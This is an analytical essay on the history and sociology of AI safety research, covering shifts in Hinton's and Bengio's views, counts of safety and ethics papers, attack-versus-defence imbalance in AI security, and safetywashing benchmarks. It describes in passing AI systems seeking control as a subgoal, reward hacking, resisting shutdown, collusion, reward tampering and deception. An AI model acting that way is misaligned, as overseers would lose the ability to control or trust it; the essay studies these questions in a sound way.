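Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* describes the reasons Hinton gave in a talk that week. He had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. But GPT-4 seemed to have about a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, with far fewer connections. Identical copies of a model can also share whatever one of them learns, while people have to teach each other slowly. Hinton now also had a more specific worry, that a system able to set its own subgoals may learn that getting more control helps it achieve almost any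 other goal.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio gives a fuller account of a similar change. For years he thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and that AI would bring society many benefits long before then. The systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat. He read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI and understood the argument, but carried on as before, "somehow looking the other way".

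When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language and apparent reasoning had impressed him. After GPT-4, he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between five and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He had thought deliberate reasoning required ingredients that AI systems still lacked, some of which he had discussed in his own papers. Yet the design had probably not changed fundamentally. OpenAI had mainly used more computing power and more or better data. Bengio then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

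As the risk link predicts, the argument for risk didn't move Bengio in 2019, when he thought the capability was remote, but did in 2023, when he thought it was close. His account is a recollection, though, and it includes another cause. He writes that researchers want to see their work as good and find it painful to think that they may have contributed to something destructive. Someone could feel this without caring what colleagues thought, and Bengio doesn't mention the field's preference for new methods.

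### Would they have said the same anyway?

Gwern's harsher charge, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, is that experts would have made the same public statements about AI risk whether or not scaling worked. The essay compares their tone to that of a 1940 Scientific American article on the atomic bomb, "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". According to Gwern, people who speak in this "voice of authority" call for calm, consider only how a new idea could fail, and avoid giving numbers that might prove wrong.

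If Gwern is right, an expert's reassurance carries no information. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that scaling will produce dangerous AI. If experts say "don't worry" 90 percent of the time regardless, hearing it leaves the chance at 20 percent. Now suppose that they say it 90 percent of the time if scaling won't produce dangerous AI but only 60 percent of the time if it will, and otherwise give a warning. After a reassurance, the chance falls to

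(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14

After a warning, it rises to

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.50

So if experts are under pressure to sound calm, listeners should learn little from their reassurances and a good deal from their warnings.

There is some evidence of such pressure. AAAI asked its panel to report on the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI, and part of the panel then proposed to reassure the public. Ng used the same comparison in 2015, 2016 and 2017, and didn't directly answer the question about the next 40 years. Hinton said he left Google so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company, although that constraint came from his employer rather than from academic colleagues.

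In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, the statement was meant to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many others shared the concern. If the concern really was hard to voice, some signatories had probably held it for years, and fewer people changed their minds that spring than the headlines suggested.

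But Gwern's charge is too sweeping. Hinton, Bengio and Selman all changed what they said when AI systems improved. Hinton's 2015 remarks, made in front of a reporter, can't have been meant to placate anyone. Some experts also gave numbers, which made their predictions testable. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of a picture would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least 20 years. His prediction failed a month later, when Google announced a system that wrote captions for pictures. He then dismissed the captions as automatic associations without understanding, which is closer to the behaviour that Gwern describes.

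A weaker form of the charge still holds. GPT-3 and the scaling laws appeared in 2020, but Hinton and Bengio changed their views only in 2023. Until then, an expert's calm was poor evidence about where scaling would lead, because even these two had not taken in the best available results. They may simply have been mistaken, and nothing in their accounts suggests that they hid a belief in the danger to stay respectable.

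### Turning distant worries into experiments

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley found a way to work on safety without first settling when human-level AI would arrive. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by badly designed machine-learning systems, and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their main example. They thought extreme scenarios about superintelligence could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

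| Problem | How the robot might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the fastest route |
| Reward hacking | It switches off its vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | It throws out someone's phone because people can't check every decision |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It uses office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

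The work on side effects shows how researchers made a vague worry precise. A designer could penalise a robot by d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the present state of the world and the starting state. But then the robot would also try to stop people from changing anything. A better approach would compare the results of the robot's plan with what would happen if it did nothing, but doing nothing can also be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

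Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising an agent's influence. One measure of influence, called empowerment, is the maximum amount of information that an agent's possible actions can carry about its future state. A robot that can only press or not press a button has an empowerment of at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, even if the button cuts off electricity to a million houses. The measure therefore misses the size of an action's effects, which is what matters here. The researchers suggested experiments simple enough for a student to run, such as giving an agent a task in a toy world full of vases and checking whether it learns to avoid them without being told to.

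A reviewer could assess such an experiment without an opinion on superintelligence. This undermined premise 4, because useful work was evidently possible in 2016. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit *Concrete Problems* with turning the concerns of philosophers such as Bostrom into a technical research agenda. Scalable oversight, for example, is a small version of the problem of supervising an AI more intelligent than its supervisors.

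Because they focused on accidents, Amodei and colleagues also had little to say about misuse or about companies racing to build AI, though they supported work on security, fairness and policy. They mentioned only briefly that a system might stop people from shutting it down. They also defined an accident by what the designer intended, so harm to a great many people doesn't count as an accident if the system did what its designer wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases and looks for aspects that such technical definitions miss.

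Bostrom had mixed feelings about practical work of this general kind. He told Khatchadourian that building bridges to researchers with more immediate concerns might be useful, but he feared that those concerns would "swallow up" the longer-term ones. *Concrete Problems* made safety research easier to publish partly because researchers could do it without accepting the case for catastrophic risk, so its growth is weak evidence that the field had become more worried.

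### Did believers in scaling worry more?

If doubts about scaling led people to dismiss the risk, we would expect those who believed in scaling to have worried more. *The Scaling Hypothesis* names five early believers: Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Amodei and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Gwern chose them because they had been right about scaling, so the list shouldn't be biased towards people who worried.

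Legg, Amodei and Sutskever worried about the risks. The 2015 letter lists Legg as an author, Amodei led the work on *Concrete Problems*, and Sutskever later founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. All three signed the 2023 statement. But Moravec looked forward to robots as humanity's descendants, and Schmidhuber has said that fears about AI are misplaced.

| | Worried about catastrophe | Not worried |
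|---|---|---|
| Expected a lot from scaling | Legg, Sutskever, Amodei | Moravec, Schmidhuber, Ng |
| Thought that AI needed new ideas | Russell | LeCun, Bengio before 2023 |

Ng's position in the table needs a qualification because he bet on larger networks at Google Brain but did not think they would lead to human-level AI.

Russell worried instead about what would happen if researchers succeeded in building a superintelligent system. He told Khatchadourian that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom described weren't real. Many other people worried without having much faith in scaling. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, about twice as many found an AI catastrophe plausible as thought that scaling would solve practically every important problem.

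These are too few people to establish a reliable correlation, but they do show that belief in scaling is neither necessary nor sufficient for concern about risk. That belief seems to have mattered most to people like Hinton and Bengio, who already understood the argument about control and thought they had plenty of time. Legg, Sutskever and Amodei may have come to both the belief and the concern because they set out to build human-level AI, which gave them reason to ask what would produce it and what it would do.

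### The critics' reasons

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep learning, rejects the catastrophic case for reasons that go beyond timing. In a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that evolution gave people a drive to seek dominance, and that a machine, however intelligent, would not have this drive unless someone built it in.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that intelligence brings a lust for power, but a weaker one to Hinton, who expects a machine to seek control because control is useful for other goals. LeCun believes that engineers can give AI systems suitable objectives and limits, just as they have made other technologies safe. The dispute is then about whether they will do so before the systems become dangerous, which can't be settled by looking at evolution or the history of aeroplanes.

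Etzioni's objection was about evidence: "I am a scientist. Show me the evidence." Bengio concedes that nobody has experience with machines more intelligent than people, or a reliable mathematical model of the next decade. He answers that caution means different things in science and in decisions. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction about a 10 percent chance. He thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Szilard's rule is sensible when the danger has a 10 percent chance, but on its own it would justify precautions against any imaginable disaster. People who use it therefore still need to give critics some argument that the probability isn't tiny.

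Other critics think talk of catastrophe draws attention and money away from people AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports a complaint that Bengio, in a talk about the future dangers of deceptive AI, did not mention how fake videos were already affecting public debate. Ng similarly said that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of workers losing their jobs. These arguments are about priorities and could be right even if the risk of catastrophe is real. Their weakness is that they assume the two concerns compete for a fixed amount of attention, when interest in one may increase interest in the other.

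Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the debate was really about religion, with people turning to metaphysics to cope with the human condition. Lanier was explaining opinions by their motives, as Gwern did from the other side. Both could be right about the motives, but that wouldn't show whether AI is dangerous.

### How bias gained academic standing

Researchers who studied present harms didn't need to convince anyone about future capabilities, because companies and governments were already using the systems. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had wrongly rated black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph.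 They misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

Machine-learning researchers could easily recognise these results as contributions, since they consisted of error rates on a test set. They also led to new mathematics, as several groups proved that a prediction program generally can't satisfy certain reasonable definitions of fairness at once. A NeurIPS workshop in 2014 was followed in 2018 by a separate conference, now called FAccT, whose reviewers also included lawyers and social scientists. According to Roytburg and Miller, 12 AI conferences published about as many papers on ethics as on safety between 2020 and 2025, and the two sets of papers had mostly different authors.

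This standing was uneven. Roytburg and Miller note that engineers find it hard to turn calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" into changes to a model, but can try to reduce a gap between two error rates. As with *Concrete Problems*, the parts of the subject that looked most like ordinary machine learning entered that field's main conferences most easily. Most authors at those conferences could still ignore the subject, as nearly all of those in Birhane and colleagues' sample of highly cited papers did.

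## Which safety problems are studied

Safety research grew from 0.5 percent of the papers at ten leading AI conferences in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when it overtook research on AI ethics. These figures come from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which also sorts the safety papers by topic.

Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from seven conferences on machine learning or language technology and three on ethics. A language model classified each paper's main focus as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning, placing borderline papers in ethics or safety. A second model then screened the 8,374 papers in those two classes, removed those that treated the subject as a side note, and assigned each remaining paper a main topic. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

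They defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The table uses their category names.

| Category | What most of the papers do | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | Work out how a model represents information and arrives at its outputs | 779 |
| Robustness, defence and systemic control | Attack models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), or make them harder to attack | 549 |
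| Capability control and unlearning | Train models to behave as intended | 398 |
| Threat modelling, elicitation and evaluations | Build safeguards, or test models for harmful output, deception or dangerous abilities | 259 |
| Scalable oversight and value learning | Supervise AI whose work people can't easily check | 132 |
| Agent foundations and alignment theory | Develop theories of how an ideal agent would reason and act | 37 |
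| Technical governance and policy | Study rules, strategy and forecasts | 28 |

Interpretability and understanding fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025, and agent foundations fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent. Robustness and defence, capability control, and threat modelling together rose from 18 to 60 percent. That combined figure includes attempts both to break models and to improve them, so it doesn't show the balance between attack and defence.

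The 2020 percentages are based on only 34 papers, so a single paper changes a share by about three points. Interpretability and agent foundations lost share even though their paper counts grew. The percentages imply that interpretability rose from 19 papers a year to about 417 and agent foundations from six to about eight, while the categories that gained share rose from six to about 770. Silva and Oduro connect the change to the spread of chat models, which gave researchers new systems to attack and constrain. Researchers might have made this shift regardless of what their field admired.

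Only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophes used to justify safety research are almost absent from its published output. This conclusion is too strong, because they assigned each paper only one main topic. A paper about detecting deception from a model's internal workings may count under interpretability. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, company reports and the conferences' special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where one would expect many dangerous-capability evaluations.

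The sorting seems fairly reliable. A second language model, from a different family and given the same instructions, matched 98 percent of the first-round decisions to keep or drop a paper and 85 percent of the topic categories. The two models could still make the same mistakes.

### How the definition changes the answer

The field looks different under a wider definition of safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, up to November 2023, for AI papers that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment. It also followed the references around 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers after the results were read. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty data and unusual inputs that lead a system to make errors. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that resist correction,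 and included the few papers on existential risk.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see AI safety as a continuation of the safety engineering done for aircraft and power stations. They worry that tying it to human extinction puts off people who want safe systems but doubt the catastrophic forecasts. Their count of papers is weaker evidence for this view than it seems, because searching for terms like "robust" favors work on robustness. They also acknowledge leaving out most preprints and all online forums, where some communities do much of their thinking about advanced AI.

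*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) also defines safety broadly, covering discrimination, harmful content and false information as well as malicious use. Chalkidis and Søgaard ran a keyword search of papers from leading machine-learning and language conferences and estimated that about 12 percent of those from 2025 were about safety, nearly twice Silva and Oduro's figure.

| Count | What it includes | Largest topic |
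|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Alignment, interpretability and security of highly capable systems | Interpretability |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 review | Mostly peer-reviewed work on safe, robust or aligned AI | Noise and outliers |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Discrimination, harmful content, false information and malicious use | False information and discrimination |

The counts also cover different years and conferences, but the definition of safety affects the count even when the papers are the same. Silva and Oduro compared their classifications with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers in both collections. In their first round, Silva and Oduro classified 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27 percent of the safety papers as safety. They put most of the other safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. So researchers largely agree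 on what counts as AI ethics but disagree on what counts as safety.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that in practice these researchers treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. They argue that the label matters because a field's boundaries affect whose work researchers read, how they judge it, and whom governments consult as experts. They want people to compare all efforts to reduce harm from AI on their merits.

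Silva and Oduro argue that whether a harm counts as a catastrophe or as bias depends on who suffers it, not how severe it is. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the others studied harm done by safety measures themselves, such as toxicity filters that work badly for speakers of African American English.

The study classes most work on social bias as ethics, so unsurprisingly few of its safety papers discuss race. Its finding about language is stronger because the study recorded each paper's vocabulary separately from whether the paper was classed as safety or ethics. But that finding shows only what authors call a harm, and an author who writes "bias" may think the harm is very severe, so it can't establish how the field ranks ethics and safety problems.

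Defining safety to include every attempt to reduce harm can also hide gaps in research, because the total number of papers can grow quickly while some problems get almost no work. By this definition, leading conferences published over 2,000 safety papers in 2025, but they published only 28 on four of the most discussed catastrophic risks in six years.

### Separate authors, shared problems

Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove the irrelevant ones. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, only 609 matched keywords from both lists. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

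The division is less complete than that figure suggests, since 51 percent of these authors used keywords from both lists. One paper with a keyword from each list was enough to put an author in this group.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the camps depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths from one camp to the other. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration arises because a few people write with many others. Only 16.9 percent of pairs with one author from each camp were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling, which is better evidence of a gap.

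*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the problems that AI ethics and AI safety researchers study. The ethics sample contains 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences. No peer-reviewed conference was devoted solely to safety, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built the safety sample from 383 papers they had collected for earlier work and another 1,397, mostly from 35 organisations. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risk categories.

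One analysis found seven kinds of risk that both AI safety and AI ethics researchers study, including unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The two groups often study the same risk for different reasons. For example, when a system is used on data that differ from its training data, safety researchers mostly worry that it will perform badly, while ethics researchers mostly worry that it will treat people unfairly.

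Other problems appear almost entirely in one group's research. Safety researchers study agents that collude or tamper with their own rewards. Ethics researchers study workers managed by algorithms and people who cannot challenge an automated decision. Ethics researchers also often involve affected people in their work, which safety researchers almost never do.

The map is better evidence of which topics exist than of how common they are, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the organisations. They also found that safety abstracts have become more like ethics abstracts. They note this may partly reflect AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform.

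### Deskilling and addiction

Some risks get little attention from either camp at the main AI conferences. Among about 18,000 papers in 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten on threats to people's thinking or mental health. They found two papers on addiction to AI assistants and none on deskilling, in which people lose abilities they hand over to AI.

A keyword search covered the technical documents that seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, published with their models between 2022 and 2025. The developers discussed discrimination from the start and gave more attention to cyberattacks and weapons in the last two years, but they said much less about deskilling and addiction. The search shows only what companies mention, so it doesn't measure how much research they do.

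Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons:

- The law requires companies to deal with some other harms.
- Companies have little commercial reason to discourage heavy use.
- A violent image is easier to identify than a slow loss of skill.
- Researchers who need publications prefer problems on which they can make quick progress.
- Academics tend to follow the companies' agenda.

Only the fourth is directly about academic credit, and Chalkidis and Søgaard say that the list relies heavily on their own perception.

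They accept that other academic fields have given these risks considerable attention. A problem missing from AI conferences may be one that another field studies. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), for example, reviews 100 empirical studies of AI and young people's safety from research on computer security and on how people use computers. Their complaint is therefore strongest when applied to the people who build and train models, who could design an assistant that encourages users to think for themselves or take a break.

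### Uneven, neglected or biased

These counts alone don't show that researchers have their priorities wrong. Whether a problem is neglected depends on its importance and tractability as well as the number of papers on it, so even a popular problem may deserve more work. Even if a problem is neglected, prestige may not be the reason.

Several groups have asked experts to set priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) collects points that a wide range of researchers broadly agree on, so it is probably a poor guide to problems few people have taken up. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 experts helped identify the most important and most cost-effective work, but only within AI security.

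*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) is the easiest survey to compare with the paper counts. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 experts rated areas they knew from a list of 105. For each area, they said how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to score each area out of 25.

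Five of Silva and Oduro's topics match areas in the survey fairly well. Where a topic covers several areas, the table averages their scores. For interpretability, these are its foundations, the analysis of features and circuits, the validation and use of its methods, and the study of how models develop during training:

(11.57 + 10.86 + 17.50 + 12.32) / 4 ≈ 13.1

Interpretability accounts for 761 of the 936 papers on the five topics (81 percent) and 13.1 of the total score of 76.8 (17 percent).

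| Topic | Papers | Share of papers | Expert score | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 81% | 13.1 | 17% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 12% | 12.4 | 16% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 4% | 11.4 | 15% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 1.5% | 20.2 | 26% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 1.2% | 19.7 | 26% |

The scores in the table run only from 11 to 20, so they can't justify giving any problem less than 15 percent or more than 26 percent of the work. Almost any real field would look lopsided by that standard. The table is therefore weak evidence that interpretability gets almost five times the work it should, or that dangerous-capability evaluations get about a twentieth.

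The experts were also judging the value of additional money, not the ideal number of papers. If a field divides its effort well, extra money should do about as much good in one area as in another, even if one area has far more researchers. In the earlier example with approaches A and B, the best split put 76 researchers on one and 24 on the other. The higher scores for deception and dangerous capabilities are therefore a reason to move some effort towards those topics, but the scores don't show how much.

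The paper counts also miss some existing work. O'Brien and colleagues point out that AI companies, non-profit evaluators such as METR, and government institutes already test for dangerous capabilities, but they still think this testing is underfunded for its importance. Some of the experts who favoured it said the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented people, which is a different explanation from prestige.

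Only three or four people rated each of the areas with the two highest scores. If one of the four who rated deception had given it a 3 instead of a 5 for importance, its score would have dropped from 20.2 to 18.1, still well above the average for interpretability. But scores within interpretability varied widely, from 10.9 for analysing features and circuits to 17.5 for validating and applying interpretability methods. An area can have too many papers of one kind and too few of another, and counting all its papers together doesn't show this.

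The survey covered technical work on models and deliberately left out social questions, so it can't show whether deskilling is neglected. Chalkidis and Søgaard instead give weight to how many people use AI assistants and what they use them for. By that standard, a modest, nonfatal harm to a billion users could matter more than the paper counts suggest.

Agent foundations has few papers, but the experts also gave it the lowest score of the five topics, so its falling share is weak evidence that researchers are ignoring a promising problem. The evidence of neglect is stronger for tests of deception and dangerous capabilities, at least at the main conferences.

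The experts O'Brien and colleagues surveyed are not independent judges of what their field rewards. The survey mainly invited people who had written prominent papers in each area, and about nine in ten of those invited did not take part. If a prestige norm had influenced which work became prominent, it could also have influenced who answered and what they considered important. Outsiders would have less at stake but would know less about which problems more research could solve.

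## How rewards for novelty shape safety research

Paper counts show which safety topics are crowded, but not why researchers chose them. AI security is a good place to look for reasons because its researchers do two kinds of work on the same systems. Some find ways to make a system fail or leak private data, and others try to prevent this. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field gives more credit for attacks than for defenses.

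### Attacks and defences

Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security from leading security conferences. Excluding duplicates, 644 were mainly about attacks and 518 about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to one. Zhang also gives ratios for 15 other surveys, which average 2.15 to one.

Both figures depend heavily on the choice of reviews. A review of one class of attack cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. A review of certified robustness, which means proving that a model will withstand a given range of attacks, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. With duplicates included, the 16 reviews cite 1.4 attack papers for every defence paper. Excluding only the review of attacks would lower the ratio to 1.1, and excluding only the review of certified robustness would raise it to 1.9.

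The 2.15 average counts all 15 surveys equally, regardless of size. Adding up their papers gives 627 on attacks and 374 on defences, or about 1.7 to one. Reviews therefore seem to cite more attacks than defences, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Reviews also don't cite every paper, and they may leave out defences that other researchers have already broken, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

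The papers cited in the 16 reviews also differ a great deal by conference.

| Field | Conferences | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| Security | USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, NDSS, ACM CCS | 3.50, 3.00, 2.33, 1.95 |
| Machine learning and general AI | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, AAAI | 0.95, 0.84, 0.82, 0.71 |
| Computer vision | CVPR, ICCV, ECCV | 4.64, 10.00, 17.00 |

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR lean towards defence, which would be surprising if attacks were easier to publish everywhere. One possible reason is that a defence can take the form of a new training method or a theorem, which reviewers there like. But many of these conferences' defence papers may have come from the single review of certified robustness. Zhang also had no data on rejected papers, so it's unclear whether reviewers at security conferences preferred attacks or just received more of them.

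Attack papers also have a logical advantage over defence papers, because one successful attack is enough to prove that a system can fail and to refute a claim that it will hold. A defence that stops any one kind of attack 95 percent of the time has only about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of stopping all of 20 unrelated kinds. Researchers can also test an attack on one version of one model in favourable conditions, but they expect a defence to work on many models without making them slow or inaccurate.

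Someone could object that a field has to learn how systems fail before it can protect them. Zhang accepts this for new areas, but points out that the gap between attacks and defences opened around 2016 and widened as the field grew, when it should have narrowed. Zhang's response is not very convincing, because the field keeps getting new systems to investigate. Zhang cites a surge of privacy attacks on language models after the release of the GPT models.

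The difficulty of defence probably explains most of the imbalance. A doctoral student would usually get a result sooner from an attack than from a defence, even if both earned equal credit. Some defences also require new hardware, which adds to the cost. Prestige may help to explain the differences between conferences, but these figures can't separate its effect from that of the difference in topics.

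### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model make a mistake. The subject took off in computer vision after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for people to notice could make a network mislabel a picture. Many researchers then proposed defences and presented them as improvements in security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that most of this work had no connection with any real security problem.

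Well over fifty papers followed nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a random picture and may alter it, as long as the size of the change, calculated pixel by pixel, stays below a limit. The defence is scored on how often the model still labels pictures correctly after the worst change the tester can find.

These rules make testing easy because a tiny change can't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. The original label still applies, so nobody has to look at the altered picture. Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce this way of scoring defences, intended it as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, the best defences mostly trained models directly to improve the score and did not seem to help against other kinds of change.

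Gilmer and colleagues had several further objections:

- They could not find a real product that an attacker could threaten only through invisible changes. Papers often mentioned self-driving cars that misread a stop sign, but signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.
- Pixel measures are a poor guide to what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel looks like nothing, but usually counts as a large change.
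- Many defences made the model worse on ordinary pictures, and so easier to fool for anyone who ignored the rules.
- Finding the worst possible change is computationally intractable in general, so testers use approximations, and a weak search makes a defence look strong. Later work had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their inventors reported.

They also tested a leading defence for systems that recognise handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it under the standard rules, but it failed every time when they allowed larger changes that left the digit easy to read.

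Goodfellow disagreed with part of this. He thought research on small changes could be useful basic science and might later benefit security. He also argued that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find and repeat them. He wanted researchers to estimate how often attackers would be present. In one comparison, a hardened model was worth the lost accuracy on ordinary inputs only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

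Newer tests have dropped the rule about small changes. Tests of language models, for example, measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or resists malicious instructions, however much the attacker has altered the input. This is closer to what Gilmer and colleagues wanted, because such attackers exist. But their complaint about weak testing still applies. Zhang cites reviews from 2024 and 2025 that describe studies with flawed controls and opponents that were too weak. Zhang's own introduction still uses altered pictures and car crashes to motivate the subject.

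Tractability explains well why researchers took up small changes, since the problem was clear and results were easy to score. It explains less well why so many of them kept the same rules after the solutions had failed to carry over. The field's benchmarking norm is probably part of the reason, because by then a better score was publishable whether or not it made any system safer. Reviewers could also easily recognise a new defence as novel, since it changed the method but not the problem.

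### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety benchmark can also mislead if more capable models automatically score better on it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as presenting gains in capability as progress on safety, and tests how easily common benchmarks allow this.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen or so capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined these into one capability score per model, giving more weight to the benchmarks that best separated the models. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation. They then arranged all safety scores so that higher meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark. A correlation of −100 percent would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed.

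| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Good answers about long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment by age, gender and race | 33.2% |
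| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite attempts to get round the refusal | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. By that standard, the top four in the table are hard to tell apart from capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations.

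The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose that one model is right 90 percent of the time and always says it is 90 percent sure, while another is right 60 percent of the time and always says 60 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

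0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

Lower Brier scores are better, so the more accurate of two equally well-calibrated models gets the lower score. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1 percent correlation.

Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should work on problems that scaling up models won't solve, which they saw as Sutton's bitter lesson applied to safety. They distrusted verbal arguments about which problems these are, because equally plausible arguments supported opposite conclusions and poorly predicted how safety benchmark scores correlated with general capabilities.

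Readers objected to the method in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper. One pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and have more safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together without capability causing the improvement in safety. If developers removed knowledge about weapons from their strongest models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive even though the benchmark had not changed. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on the models tested, but defended them as a practical starting point.

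The objection is serious for anyone who wants to use the figures to set priorities. The post itself mentions that TruthfulQA had seemed less closely tied to capability among weaker models, so an earlier test might have listed misconceptions among the problems that scaling would not solve. Some link between capability and safety is also unavoidable. The 2026 assessment *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* gives the example that GPT-5 might be rated less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-5 can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't.

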